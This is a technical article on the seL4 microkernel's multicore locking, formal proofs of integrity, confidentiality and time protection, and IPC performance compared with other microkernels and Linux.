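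Elphinstone and colleagues changed the kernel so that each page table records which cores have used it. Before deleting a page table, the kernel interrupts those cores and makes them switch to their idle threads, whose control blocks and page tables always exist. The kernel treats threads running on other cores similarly.

This code is outside the proofs, and it is easy to get wrong. The July 2026 release notes for seL4 16.0.0 describe a bug in x86 multicore kernels. If one core was stopping another just as a thread on the second core was about to take the lock, the kernel corrupted the address at which that thread was due to resume.

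### How far one lock scales

In *For a microkernel, a big lock is fine* (2015), Peters, Danis and colleagues argued that one lock would be enough for cores that share a cache. Linux performs badly with a single lock because its system calls are long, but a microkernel's calls take only a few hundred cycles, so cores seldom have to wait.

Elphinstone and colleagues tested this with pairs of threads that exchanged messages, one pair per core, with a random delay between calls. They modelled the lock as a repairman who serves one broken machine at a time. If each call holds the lock for s cycles and a core works for a cycles between calls, one core makes a call every a + s cycles. The lock can serve at most one call every s cycles, so about (a + s)/s cores saturate it.

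The model fitted their measurements on a 14-core Intel processor with s = 358 cycles. A core running alone held the lock for only 164 cycles, so much of the 358 was time spent moving the lock between caches. With a = 2,000, the lock saturates at 2,358/358, or about 6.6 cores, so most of the remaining cores' capacity is wasted. The team concluded that a program would need an average delay of about 4,000 cycles to use all 14 cores, and 16,000 to use 28 cores on two processors, because passing the lock between processors takes longer.

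They also built a version with separate locks for individual threads and message endpoints. A typical message then takes four locks, and those on the two threads have to be taken in order of memory address to prevent deadlock. On a single core with nobody waiting, the extra cost of a message was as follows:

| Processor | One big lock | Fine-grained locks |
|---|---|---|
| Intel x86 | about 3% | 20% |
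| Arm | 23% | over 70% |

On a four-core Arm chip, the single-lock kernel scaled perfectly even with only 500 cycles between calls, and it outperformed the fine-grained version. In a deliberately extreme database test on the Intel machine, the single-lock kernel's throughput began to fall after five cores. Results for that test came from single runs, so small differences mean little. A third version, which used Intel's hardware transactions to run kernel code speculatively without taking the lock, did best in that test, but Intel has since disabled the feature on many processors.

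Ten years later, the same research group is less satisfied with the big lock. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports that it can add around 50 per cent to critical seL4 operations. The abstract does not specify the processor or the operations, so the figure is hard to compare with the earlier 3 and 23 per cent. It does not contradict the scaling results, because it concerns the overhead of taking the lock even when no other core is competing for it. As the rest of the call gets faster, that overhead grows relative to it.

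### Proving the lock itself

The proof of a kernel with one lock would depend on the lock being correct, and several cores can run the lock's code at once. seL4 uses a CLH lock, which makes cores wait in a queue. Each core has a node, a small record marked either "pending" or "granted". To join the queue, a core marks its node pending and, in one indivisible step, swaps a pointer to it with the pointer to the last node in the queue. It then waits until the node ahead of it is marked granted. To release the lock, a core marks its own node granted and keeps the node that was ahead of it to use the next time it queues.

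Suppose core 1 holds the lock when core 2 and then core 3 join the queue. Core 2 repeatedly reads core 1's node, and core 3 reads core 2's. When core 1 marks its node granted, the change affects only core 2, so the cores get the lock in order of arrival. Each core reads from its own cache while it waits, and traffic between caches occurs only when the lock passes to another core.

*Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures* (Colvin, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proves the lock algorithm correct in Isabelle using rely/guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones developed in the 1980s. This method adds two conditions to Hoare's precondition and postcondition. The rely states what other threads may do to the shared state while a thread runs, and the guarantee states what that thread may do to it.

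For the CLH lock, each thread relies on the others never to add it to the queue, remove it, or move it further from the front, and guarantees the same to them. The thread at the front holds the lock, so it keeps the lock until it leaves the queue, and no other thread can hold it in the meantime. Because all threads keep to the same contract, the team could prove the code for one thread and apply the result to any number, without examining their interleavings.

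Other cores do not always observe one core's steps in source-code order. McLeod gives an example in which A and B both start at 0. One core sets A to 1 and then reads B, while another sets B to 1 and then reads A. In every interleaving, the core that reads last reads 1. On modern processors, both cores can read 0, because a write may take effect for other cores only after a later read by the writing core. A lock fails if its "granted" mark becomes visible before the data written under the lock, since the next core would then read old data. Colvin and colleagues analysed which reorderings the CLH lock code can tolerate and which the programmer must prevent.

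They verified code similar to seL4's but without its interrupt handling, and only laid the groundwork for proving that every waiting thread eventually gets the lock. The kernel code that runs under the lock still has no proof for multicore use. Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification* describes an earlier project in which Heiser's group applied rely/guarantee and related methods to a small real-time system called eChronos and to a multicore seL4.

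### One kernel per core

The multikernel design runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and gives each copy its own memory and devices. The copies share no kernel data, so they need no kernel lock. Michael von Tessin proposed an early version of this approach in *The Clustered Multikernel* as a way to verify multiprocessor kernels.

Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, divides the concurrency on a multicore machine into three kinds. First, user programs on different cores may interfere with each other, which matters for proofs about a whole system but not for the kernel's own proof. Second, a user program on one core may act while the kernel runs on another, which requires a proof that the kernel does not depend on memory such programs can change. Third, two kernels may run at once, a problem the multikernel removes by having them share nothing.

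The separation is inconvenient for people building systems on a multikernel. On an ordinary seL4 system, one program can call another through the kernel. In a multikernel, a program communicates with a program on another core by writing to shared memory and using a capability to interrupt that core. The kernel there notifies the receiving program, and libraries have to provide anything resembling a normal call. A thread can't simply move to a less busy core, because the kernel on that core has no record of it. McLeod expects these limits to matter less in systems whose components never change after start-up, and LionsOS is one of those.

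The start-up code also has to change. At the 2026 summit, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on seL4, pointed out that the kernel itself now chooses at boot which memory to use. Several copies of the kernel need separate shares of memory, and the firmware's memory map does not define those shares. He proposed that a separate program divide the memory before the kernels start.

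Most of the verification work is in reusing seL4's existing proofs, all of which treat a kernel operation as a single uninterrupted step. In the existing model, an operation takes a state and returns a set of possible results and new states. Lewis and his colleagues at Proofcraft built a prototype model that also returns a trace of the steps taken by the operation and its surroundings. They hope to carry the old proofs over where the kernel's surroundings can't interfere.

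The plan for verifying the multikernel has seven stages, and only the last, the functional-correctness proof, deals with full concurrency. The earlier stages add partial assurance, for instance through a sequential proof that each kernel's resources stay separate. The first stage, which verified the code changes as if they ran on a single core, was complete by 2024. In March 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* scheduled the whole project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. The Foundation announced several other finished proofs in 2026, but no multikernel milestone.

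Riverside Research, an American non-profit, presented another approach at the same summit. Its prototype runs the kernel on only one core, and the other cores forward their system calls to it. This keeps the kernel sequential, but every call from another core requires a round trip to the kernel's core.

None of these designs prevents programs on different cores from learning about each other through shared caches, which needs separate protection.

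### Proving concurrent kernel code directly

In 2016, Ronghui Gu, Zhong Shao and colleagues at Yale University used Coq to prove the functional correctness of a multicore version of CertiKOS, showing that a proof can cover concurrency inside a kernel. The kernel has about 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly and uses fine-grained locks.

The CertiKOS kernel is a stack of layers, each with its own specification, and each function is verified against the layer beneath it. The lowest layers contain the locks, including a ticket lock, in which a core takes the next number and waits its turn. Verifying this lock required reasoning about individual memory operations by several cores, but the layers above can treat taking the lock as a single event. Higher layers can then treat a shared queue built on the lock as a list with atomic operations, which the scheduler uses without referring to locks.

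The specifications also describe the other cores. A shared log records every event that cores can observe, such as taking a lock or adding a thread to a queue. The team proved each function correct for any sequence of events the other cores might add to the log, provided those cores follow rules such as releasing a lock only when they hold it. They then proved that every core follows the rules, much as in rely/guarantee reasoning. They also proved that system calls finish, which required proving that no core waits forever for a lock.

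The Yale team needed roughly 95,000 lines of specification and proof, or about 15 for each line of code, and reported around two person-years of work for the concurrent kernel. They started from a sequential version they had already verified, so the effort isn't directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years. The proof also assumes that all cores see writes to shared memory in the same order, which x86 processors do not guarantee by themselves. CertiKOS offers a simpler set of services than seL4, and its designers chose the layers with the proof in mind. Lewis argues that existing methods work for small or self-contained code, whereas seL4's features all depend on each other.

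Atmosphere, a microkernel that Xiangdong Chen, Anton Burtsev and colleagues presented in 2025, was verified with much newer tools but keeps the restriction on concurrency. It runs on multicore machines under one big lock, with interrupts disabled in the kernel. Its developers used the better tools to reduce the effort of sequential proofs. They wrote about 6,000 lines of executable Rust and verified them with Verus, which uses Rust's ownership rules and an SMT solver. The proof that the kernel refines its abstract specification took a few person-years. It needed between three and four lines of proof and specification per line of code, far fewer than seL4 or CertiKOS.

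### Ravenscar and Jorvik

SPARK applies a similar restriction to application programs through its Ravenscar and Jorvik profiles. Ravenscar takes its name from the Yorkshire village where its designers met in 1997. A Ravenscar program has a fixed set of tasks, Ada's term for threads, which start with the program and never end. Tasks share data mainly through protected objects, which allow only one task at a time to change their contents:

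```ada
protected Counter is
   procedure Add_One;
private
   Count : Natural := 0;
end Counter;
```

Two tasks that call `Add_One` can't lose an update, because each call completes before the next begins. GNATprove rejects a program in which tasks share an ordinary variable without such protection.

Each protected object also has a ceiling priority, at least as high as the priority of any task that uses it. Suppose tasks with priorities 5 and 10 share an object whose ceiling is 10. While the first task is inside the object, it runs at priority 10, so on a single core the second task cannot interrupt it. If one protected object calls another, the called object's ceiling must be at least as high as the caller's, and GNATprove checks this. With these rules, tasks on one core cannot deadlock over protected objects.

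A task can also wait at an entry, an operation that stays closed until a condition becomes true. In Ravenscar, each object may have one entry, only one task may wait there, and the condition must be a single Boolean variable. These limits make it easier to calculate how long a task can be delayed. Jorvik, a later profile, permits several entries per object, queues of waiting tasks and more complex conditions, which makes the calculation harder.

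GNATprove verifies each task as a sequential program and assumes that other tasks may have changed a protected object between calls. When it checks `Add_One`, it assumes only that `Count` is a non-negative integer, so it reports a possible overflow even if the program calls `Add_One` only ten times. The programmer has to add a limit inside the object or state a narrower range for `Count`.

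## Proofs of integrity, confidentiality and timing in seL4

The functional-correctness proof shows that seL4 behaves as its abstract specification describes, but a specification can describe an insecure kernel. If the specification let any thread overwrite any other thread's memory, C code that did so would still count as correct. The specification is too long for anyone to rule out such flaws by reading it.

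seL4's developers did once find a few violations of access control in the specification itself. They involved rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities to threads, and the developers removed them. Another gap is still open. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that nobody has yet proved that the specification matches the descriptions of system calls in seL4's manual, which are what programmers rely on.

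The seL4 team therefore proved much shorter statements about the specification. Integrity means a program cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality means it cannot learn about data without authority. The team also proved availability, which for memory depends largely on the kernel having no heap.

### Integrity

*seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) uses a small system of two partitions, here called Sensor and Logger. A partition is a group of programs that the kernel keeps apart from other partitions. Sensor writes its readings to a page of memory that Logger can read, and it can signal Logger through a notification object, which never makes the sender wait. Logger holds an encryption key that Sensor must not learn.

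An access policy gives every kernel object and page a label and lists what each label may do to the others:

```
(Sensor, Send, Logger)
(Logger, Read, Sensor)
each partition has full authority over itself
```

A running seL4 system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so a policy this short is much easier to review than the kernel's actual state. Let auth(s) be all the authority present in a kernel state s, written in terms of these labels. Most of this authority comes from capabilities, but some comes from existing page table mappings. A thread's unfinished send also carries authority, because the kernel does not check the capability again when the send completes.

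Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011), in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two theorems about any kernel call in which partition c takes the system from state s to state s′ under a policy P:

- **Authority confinement:** if auth(s) ⊆ P, then auth(s′) ⊆ P.
- **Integrity:** if auth(s) ⊆ P, then everything that differs between s and s′ either belongs to c or is something that P lets c change.

When Logger runs, nothing in Sensor changes, because Logger has only Read authority there. When Sensor sends a signal, the kernel may update the notification object and wake a Logger thread waiting for it, but changes nothing else in Logger. Authority confinement ensures that the next call also starts from a state that fits the policy, so both results hold for any sequence of calls.

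The theorems apply only to policies under which the running partition does not have complete control over another and partitions cannot send each other capabilities. If partitions could send capabilities, a sender could interfere with a receiver by placing a capability in the receiver's table and later revoking it.

Real systems often contain a component that needs such power. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different secrecy levels. A full copy of Linux acts as the router, and a small manager deletes it and creates a fresh one each time the user switches networks. The theorems limit what Linux can do, so nobody has to verify its millions of lines of code. They do not limit the manager, so its code needs a separate proof.

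The integrity work took ten person-months and 10,500 lines of Isabelle, and required no changes to the kernel. In two earlier attempts, the team had tried and failed to show that seL4 refines an established model of how capabilities spread. A single seL4 call often does what the model splits into several steps, and the states in between broke the model's rules. The team avoided this problem by using a fixed policy as an upper limit.

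### Confidentiality

Reading data does not change it, so comparing the states before and after a call cannot show whether a partition has obtained a secret. Murray and colleagues instead compared two possible runs of the system, an approach called noninterference. If two runs differ only in a secret, an observer who is not allowed to know the secret must see the same thing in both.

Write s ~p t if everything that partition p may read is the same in states s and t. Let c be the running partition, and let s and t be any two states that the system can reach. The theorem for one step is:

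```
if    s ~p t
and   s and t agree on the scheduler's own data
and   s ~c t, in case the policy lets c send information to p
then  s′ ~p t′ for every s′ that can follow s and every t′ that can follow t
```

Suppose the last bit of Logger's key is 0 in s and 1 in t, and everything else is the same. Sensor cannot read the key, so s ~Sensor t. The proof has to cover what can happen next:

- If Logger runs, it cannot change anything in Sensor, by the integrity theorem. The two runs still look alike to Sensor.
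- If Sensor runs, it starts with the same memory and registers in both runs. The kernel must answer its calls using only data that Sensor may know.
- If Sensor signals Logger, the kernel has to read the notification object, which belongs to Logger. Logger may have acted differently depending on its key, so a thread may be waiting there in one run and not in the other. Sensor must see the same result either way.

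Proofs of the last kind were among the hardest, because the researchers had to work through every state the notification object could be in. They also had to show that a switch between partitions leaves nothing behind in the processor's registers or in a page that the Arm version of seL4 shares among all threads.

Information may still flow from Sensor to Logger. If Sensor's readings differ between the two runs, then s ~Logger t is false, because Logger may read them, and the theorem does not apply. Applying the result at each step extends it to runs of any length. The policy can also let a secret pass from a browser to the network through an encryption service, but not directly.

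### Why refinement can break confidentiality

Integrity carries over easily from the specification to the C code because it is a property of individual runs, and the specification allows every run of the code. Confidentiality may not carry over, because it depends on comparing runs.

Suppose a specification requires a call to return either 0 or 1 and doesn't connect the result to Logger's key. A kernel that always returned the last bit of the key would still refine the specification, because both values are allowed, but it would leak that bit.

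The theorem prevents this by requiring *every* s′ and *every* t′ to look alike. The specification in the example fails because the call could return 0 in one run and 1 in the other. A specification that passes leaves open no choice that an observer could see. Code that refines it can only reach states that the specification allows, so the states the code reaches also look alike.

seL4's specification had left such choices open. For example, its scheduler could pick any ready thread. In other cases, what a program saw depended on details of the C data structures that the specification did not include. Murray and colleagues had to make the specification more precise until no visible choice remained, and then repair the proofs of functional correctness and integrity. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. Choices that programs cannot see, such as how the kernel numbers address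 spaces internally, could stay open.

They also added a partition scheduler to the kernel, which was the only change to the C code apart from one small simplification. It gives each partition time slices of fixed length in a fixed order. If Logger has nothing to do, the processor idles until Logger's slice ends. If Sensor started early instead, it could tell that Logger had been idle.

Finally, the proof restricts how partitions may use the kernel:

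- Only the timer may raise interrupts, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly.
- Devices may not write to memory directly. Hardware called an IOMMU can confine such devices, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the verified versions takes it into account.
- Partitions may not exchange ordinary messages, because a sender has to wait until the receiver is ready and so learns something about it.
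- Partitions may not destroy the channels between them.

The last rule surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. If Sensor deletes its capability to the notification object, the kernel destroys the object only if Logger has no capability to it either, so the deletion leaks information about Logger to Sensor. To prevent this, the program that sets up the system puts a spare copy of each such capability in a table that no partition can reach.

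Programs inside a partition can still use almost the whole kernel, and a partition can run a modified version of Linux. The proof is 27,756 lines long and, apart from the scheduler, exposed no leak that required changing the C code.

### The layout of capabilities

Both theorems assume that the first process configures the system to match the policy, and a mistake in that setup can void the guarantee. Andronick warns users in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified.

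Developers can describe the starting state in capDL, a language for listing which component holds which capabilities. In simplified form, the example looks like this:

```
Sensor page table:    readings page, read and write
Logger page table:    readings page, read
Sensor capabilities:  notification, send
Logger capabilities:  notification, receive
```

If a developer writes "read and write" in the second line by mistake, malicious code in Logger can copy the key into the readings page, where Sensor can read it. The kernel has correctly enforced the layout it was given, but auth(s) now contains (Logger, Write, Sensor), which is not in the policy, so the theorems no longer apply. Adding that line to the policy would make them apply again, but the policy would then allow information to flow both ways.

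The system could also be set up differently from its capDL description. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a verified initialiser can read the description and is proved to configure the system to match it, but the Foundation lists this proof for only one 32-bit Arm configuration. According to the same page, confidentiality holds between domains, which are partitions with their own time slices, but not between arbitrary pairs of threads.

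### Which processors the proofs cover

The team first proved the security theorems for 32-bit Arm. In August 2021, microkerneldude announced the integrity proof for 64-bit RISC-V in *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* and complained that, on Arm, the full set of proofs covered only an obsolescent version of the architecture. The seL4 Foundation then announced the confidentiality proof for RISC-V in *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V*. The Foundation also reported that in 2026 Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which finished the security proofs for that architecture.

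| Architecture | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Proof extends to the binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since 2026 | not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | not listed |

Each proof holds only for particular configurations. On 32-bit Arm, for example, the configurations for hosting virtual machines have only the functional-correctness proof. A cloud provider that runs seL4 on x86 processors, which most servers use, has no proof that the kernel isolates one customer from another.

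The 64-bit Arm proof needed new techniques. Barry (2026), a Proofcraft engineer, explained that it had to cover floating-point units and virtual processors, whose contents can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches threads. In 2013, Murray and colleagues had warned that if someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still go through because the formal model would not include those registers.

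### Timing channels

The theorems assume that a partition can observe memory, registers and the count of timer ticks, but not how long an instruction takes. Real programs can measure this time, which depends on hardware state that partitions share, such as caches, branch predictors and the tables that speed up address translation. Timing channels through this microarchitectural state, which the processor's official description does not include, can leak information even when every capability is correct.

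Suppose each partition runs for 10 milliseconds at a time, and the processor has a 32 KiB first-level data cache, divided into 64 sets of eight 64-byte lines. Sensor fills the cache with data. During its turn, malicious code in Logger picks one of the sets and loads enough data to push out Sensor's data. When Sensor runs again, it times its reads from each set. Which of the 64 sets is slow conveys 6 bits. Without noise, sending a 256-bit key takes 43 rounds of 20 milliseconds, or less than a second.

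Cryptographic code whose timing does not depend on secrets does not help when Logger's code leaks the key on purpose. The kernel adds further channels. Because seL4 keeps interrupts disabled while it runs, Logger can delay Sensor's start by making a system call just before its own time slice ends. Murray and colleagues knew of this channel but left it open because they thought the right remedy depended on how much speed a particular system could give up.

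### Time protection

In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues proposed that the operating system should prevent timing leaks just as it protects memory, and they built a prototype into seL4. The prototype combines partitioning, flushing and padding.

Partitioning works for the large caches outside the processor core. In a 1 MiB cache with 16 lines in each set, physical addresses 64 KiB apart map to the same set. Since 64 KiB holds 16 pages of 4 KiB, a page's physical address determines which sixteenth of the cache, called a colour, it uses. If Sensor gets pages of colours 0 to 7 and Logger gets pages of colours 8 to 15, neither can push the other's data out. The kernel also needs a separate copy of its code and stack for each partition, in that partition's colours.

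Colouring wastes memory, because it ties each partition's share of memory to its share of the cache. If Logger needs three quarters of the memory, it gets three quarters of the cache, whether or not it can use that much. Colouring also cannot partition the first-level cache in the example, where the range repeats every 4 KiB. Every page covers all the sets, so there is only one colour.

The kernel therefore has to flush (reset) the state inside the core whenever it switches partitions. Flushing takes longer if Logger has modified more data, because the processor has to write that data back to memory, so the duration is itself a channel. The kernel closes this channel by padding the switch to a fixed length. If the flush takes between 5 and 40 microseconds and a late system call can add up to 10, the kernel always starts Sensor 50 microseconds after the end of the slice. This takes up 0.5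 per cent of the processor's time with slices of 10 milliseconds, and 5 per cent with slices of 1 millisecond. The padding must cover the longest possible delay, and finding that delay requires a worst-case analysis of the kernel's running time.

Sison reports that the measurements showed time protection was effective where the hardware supported it, and that padding in software worked. But the x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested had no instruction to flush many parts of the core's state, and some of those parts could not be turned off, so some channels stayed open. On x86, flushing the first-level cache also meant flushing all the others, which is very slow. Ge sometimes filled a cache with known data instead of flushing it. Sison's group could not verify this method without knowing exactly how each cache chooses which data to discard, and manufacturers are unlikely to reveal that.

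Researchers at UNSW and ETH Zürich have since shown that hardware can provide what is missing. They added an instruction, `fence.t`, to an open-source RISC-V design. It flushes all the state in the core and then waits until a set time. They also added a last-level cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and flush one part at a time.

### Proving that timing channels are absent

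*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof can use a much simpler model than one of how long every instruction takes, because it only has to show that no shared hardware state carries anything from one partition to the next.

Sison, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, followed this idea in Isabelle. Their model divides the hidden hardware state into state the kernel can partition and state it can flush. For each address, it records only whether a program has affected the corresponding state. The model includes a clock, and an operation's duration can depend on this state in any way. At each switch, the kernel in the model flushes the cache entries for the memory it shares between partitions, flushes the core's state, changes to the next partition and waits until a fixed time.

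The 2013 definition of confidentiality was too weak for this purpose. Because Sensor may send information to Logger, that definition lets Logger learn anything Sensor can observe while Sensor runs, including the traces Sensor leaves in caches once the model includes them. The new definition limits the flow to channels the policy names, such as the readings page. This limit matters most when information passes through a trusted component. If a browser could signal an encryption service through the cache, and the service could affect the network driver in the same way, the service might leak secrets without its programmers knowing.

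Sison and colleagues proved that their model, which describes operating systems in general rather than seL4's code, satisfies the new definition. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, formalised time protection in a way they could link to seL4's existing proofs of information flow. In 2026, Sison still described the proof that seL4 itself enforces time protection as work in progress. The theorem about ordinary data channels therefore covers seL4's C code, while the evidence for timing consists of a proof about a model and measurements on a few processors.

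A finished proof would still assume that the processor's flush instruction clears everything it should, and it would apply only to processors that have such an instruction.

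## What verification cost seL4 in speed and convenience

Early experience suggested that a verified kernel would be slow. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built UCLA Secure Unix and set out to prove by refinement that its kernel met a specification, as described in *Specification and Verification of the UCLA Unix Security Kernel* (Walker, Kemmerer and Popek, 1980). The team reported that the simplifications needed for the proof had made the kernel about ten times slower. According to Heiser and his co-authors, the project took five person-years and completed 90 per cent of the specification but only 20 per cent of the proofs.

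The seL4 project aimed to lose no more than 10 per cent of speed compared with the fastest kernels of the time. *Performance*, the project's page of benchmark results, states this target and claims that seL4 now outperforms any other microkernel by a factor of two to ten on key benchmarks. The main benchmark is inter-process communication (IPC), the call that isolated programs on a microkernel use to access each other's services.

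### The price of one call

When a program on Linux reads a file, it enters the kernel once, and the kernel does the work. On seL4 the file system is a separate program. The reading program enters the kernel, which switches to the file system's address space and resumes the file system there. The reply goes back through the kernel in the same way. If the disk driver is also a separate program, the file system makes a similar round trip to it.

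Mi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *SkyBridge*, a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, measured each step of a one-way message on an Intel Skylake processor running seL4:

| Step | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Enter the kernel | 82 |
| Swap a base register on the way in and on the way out | 52 |
| Switch address space | 186 |
| seL4's own work, such as checking capabilities | 98 |
| Return to user level | 75 |
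| Total | 493 |

The hardware accounts for 395 of the 493 cycles. Even a kernel that did no checking would take only 20 per cent fewer cycles on this processor, so verification cannot have added more than that to this path. Processors vulnerable to Meltdown, an attack that lets an ordinary program read kernel memory, need a second address-space switch, which brings the total to 679 cycles.

seL4 is this quick only on its fastpath, a short stretch of code for the commonest case. The message must fit in the processor's registers, so that the kernel has nothing to copy through memory, and it must not carry any capabilities. The kernel then switches straight to the receiver without consulting the scheduler. All other messages go through slower, general code.

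### Who measured what

In 2009 Heiser's team timed one-way messages on a 532 MHz ARM11 processor, with the code and data already in the cache. seL4 took 224 cycles. On the same board, OKL4, another L4-family kernel, took 206 cycles on a hand-written assembly path and 756 in unoptimised C. seL4 was 9 per cent slower than the assembly path, just inside its target. The comparison is like for like, and the team had little reason to make OKL4 look slow, because Heiser also worked for the company that made it.

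seL4's fast C path was not yet part of the verified code in 2009, so strictly speaking the 224 cycles belonged to an unverified kernel. The team had verified the path by 2014. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics*, a list kept by Heiser's group, the time on an ARM11 at the same clock speed had fallen to 188 cycles by 2013.

Cycle counts from different processors are a poor way to compare kernels. In the same list, an older L4 kernel called Hazelnut took 273 cycles on a Pentium II and 1,008 on a Pentium 4. The same problem affects comparisons between the figures that the seL4 project generated in November 2026 and those in the *Performance Overview* published by the developers of L4Re, a rival microkernel formerly called Fiasco.OC. All the figures below are for one-way messages between address spaces.

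| Kernel | Processor | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Arm Cortex-A9 | 372 call, 354 reply |
| seL4 | Arm Cortex-A57 | 419 call, 431 reply |
| seL4 | RISC-V U54 | 744 call, 751 reply |
| seL4 | Intel Haswell | 790 call, 653 reply |
| seL4 | Intel Skylake, no Meltdown protection | 741 call, 597 reply |
| L4Re | Arm Cortex-A53 | 691 |
| L4Re | Arm Cortex-A72 | 702 |
| L4Re | Arm Cortex-A76 | 384 |

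The two lists have no processor in common. seL4 on the A57 looks 1.7 times as fast as L4Re on the A72 but slightly slower than L4Re on the A76. L4Re's time also depends on configuration, rising on the A72 from 702 to 1,600 cycles when the kernel runs at the privilege level meant for hypervisors.

Timing several kernels on one machine avoids these problems. Mi and colleagues compared three kernels on a Skylake processor. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Microkernel Goes General*, compared seL4 and Fiasco.OC with Huawei's HongMeng kernel on a Raspberry Pi 4 (Cortex-A72). The figures below are round-trip times in cycles.

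| Test | seL4 | Fiasco.OC | Third kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake, both programs on one core | 986 | 2,717 | 8,157 (Google's Zircon) |
| Skylake, programs on different cores | 6,764 | 8,440 | 20,099 (Zircon) |
| Raspberry Pi 4, one core | 1,376 | 2,883 | 1,439 (HongMeng) |

The first row supports the project's claim. seL4 was 2.8 times as fast as Fiasco.OC and 8.3 times as fast as Zircon. Its lead over Fiasco.OC shrank to 25 per cent between cores, where the fastpath does not apply and the kernel has to interrupt the other core, which takes 1,913 cycles. On the Raspberry Pi, seL4 was only 5 per cent faster than HongMeng when HongMeng's services were fully isolated in user space, so the claim does not hold for every microkernel.

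It may not hold for the current version of L4Re either. Doubling L4Re's own one-way figure for the Cortex-A72 gives 1,404 cycles, almost the same as the 1,376 that Chen and colleagues measured for seL4 and less than half of what they measured for Fiasco.OC. L4Re's developers had switched off the kernel's internal checks, and they may have tested a newer version or timed messages differently. Someone would have to run the current versions of both kernels on the same board to find out.

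The seL4 project doesn't benchmark rival kernels. Heiser explained on a mailing list that people might not believe his group's measurements of rivals, or that the group might fail to tune them properly. He preferred to publish reproducible figures for seL4 and let others challenge them, and he cited the SkyBridge paper, by Mi and colleagues, as independent support. A user called Leo replied that a claim without comparisons was no better than a comparison people might doubt. Mi and colleagues had no stake in seL4's success, since they were proposing their own mechanism, but Haibo Chen is an author of both their study and the HongMeng one, so the two studies come from connected groups.

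The project's own newer measurements also show seL4 running slower than in the 2019 study. A call and a reply on Skylake now take 1,338 cycles in total, compared with 986 in 2019, again without Meltdown protection. On the Cortex-A9, a message took 316 cycles in 2013, and a call now takes 372. Compilers and test programs have changed, so part of the increase may come from differences in how the times were measured.

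Other designs are faster because they change how programs communicate. SkyBridge, built by Mi and colleagues, uses an Intel virtualisation instruction to let a program jump directly into a service's address space. A round trip takes 396 cycles, even on seL4. SkyBridge requires a hypervisor of about 1,500 lines beneath the kernel and changes to about 200 lines of the kernel, and seL4's proofs cover none of this code. *Harmonizing Performance and Isolation in Microkernels with Efficient Intra-kernel Isolation and Communication* describes a kernel that moves services into kernel space, isolates them with a hardware memory-protection feature, and completes a round trip in as few as 109 cycles.

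### What an IPC figure leaves out

IPC benchmarks repeat the same call in a tight loop, so everything the call needs is already in the cache. In a real program, each switch also pushes the program's own data out of the caches and the tables that speed up address translation.

Mi and colleagues measured how much separating programs slows them down on seL4, using a client, an encryption service and a small database. When all three shared one address space and called each other as ordinary functions, an operation on 16-byte records took 2,707 cycles. Adding a delay to each function call equal to the direct cost of an IPC raised the time to 4,735 cycles. With real IPC between separate programs, it was 7,929. Lost cache contents therefore added about 3,200 cycles, compared with about 2,000 for the messages themselves. With 1,024-byte records, the programs did more work between messages, and separating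 them increased the time per operation by 40 per cent, down from 193 per cent with 16-byte records.

A kernel's IPC speed also predicts application speed poorly. The same researchers ran the SQLite database with its file system and disk in separate programs. With a server thread on each core, seL4 handled 14,025 queries a second and Zircon 9,536, so seL4 was 1.5 times as fast, although its IPC is eight times as fast. Fiasco.OC inserted 1,685 records a second and Zircon 2,468, although Fiasco.OC's IPC is three times as fast. But IPC still mattered, because SkyBridge increased seL4's insert rate by 87.5 per cent.

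### LionsOS against Linux

Heiser's group tested a complete system in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025), measuring LionsOS, its own operating system for embedded devices, against Linux. LionsOS handles networking with several small programs, and each packet passes through most of them, so seL4 switches between programs very often. A separate machine sent packets at increasing rates, and the system under test had to send each one back.

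On an Arm board using one core at 1 GHz, LionsOS handled the network card's full gigabit per second and left about a third of the core idle. Linux used the whole core at 500 megabits per second. LionsOS also returned packets three to ten times sooner than Linux. On an Intel Xeon with a 10-gigabit card, LionsOS also handled the full rate, with about 20 per cent of the core idle, while Linux reached its limit at 4 gigabits per second.

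Running on several cores raised LionsOS's total processor use from 64 to 78 per cent of one core on the Arm board and almost doubled it on the Xeon, because messages between cores take longer than messages within one. Linux's throughput on the Xeon almost doubled when the researchers split the test program in two, but it still fell short of LionsOS's.

The team then tested how much the speed of IPC mattered. From the 2019 figures, they calculated that a one-way message takes about 865 more cycles on Fiasco.OC than on seL4, and 3,585 more on Zircon. They added these delays to every seL4 system call in the Intel test. The system still handled the full load with either delay, but only just with Zircon's. Subtracting 493 cycles from every call, to simulate IPC that took no time, made little difference.

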